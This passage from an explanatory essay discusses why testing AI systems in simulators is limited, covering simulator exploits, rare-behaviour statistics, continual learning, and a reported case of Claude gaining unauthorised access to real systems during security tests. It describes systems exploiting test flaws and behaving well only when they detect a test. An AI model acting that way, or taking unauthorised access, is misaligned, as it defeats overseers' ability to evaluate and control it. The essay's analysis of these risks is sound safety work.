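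Testing the system in a simulator first restricts it least, since it can try anything there without hurting anyone. But the system will miss strategies that depend on whatever the simulator leaves out, and it may learn others that exploit the simulator's flaws, like the seekers that rode on boxes. Testing can also miss rare behaviour. If a system does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 test tasks will reveal it. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires about 30,000 tasks.

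A supposed simulation can also turn out to be connected to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, so such incidents were rare across Anthropic's testing and training. Relying on simulation still carries a risk, because a model that has learned to act freely in simulated networks may do the same in a real network that it mistakes for a simulated one.

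Silver and Sutton's proposal makes this remedy harder to use. They want systems that keep learning while in use, so a system will be somewhat different a year after it passed the test. Developers could stop the learning after the test, but then the system would not find the new strategies that continual learning is meant to find. Or they could test each new version before it acts, which would leave more room for new strategies but slow the system down. Either way, a system that can tell a test from real work could behave well only during the test, and Byrnes's objection depends on that possibility.
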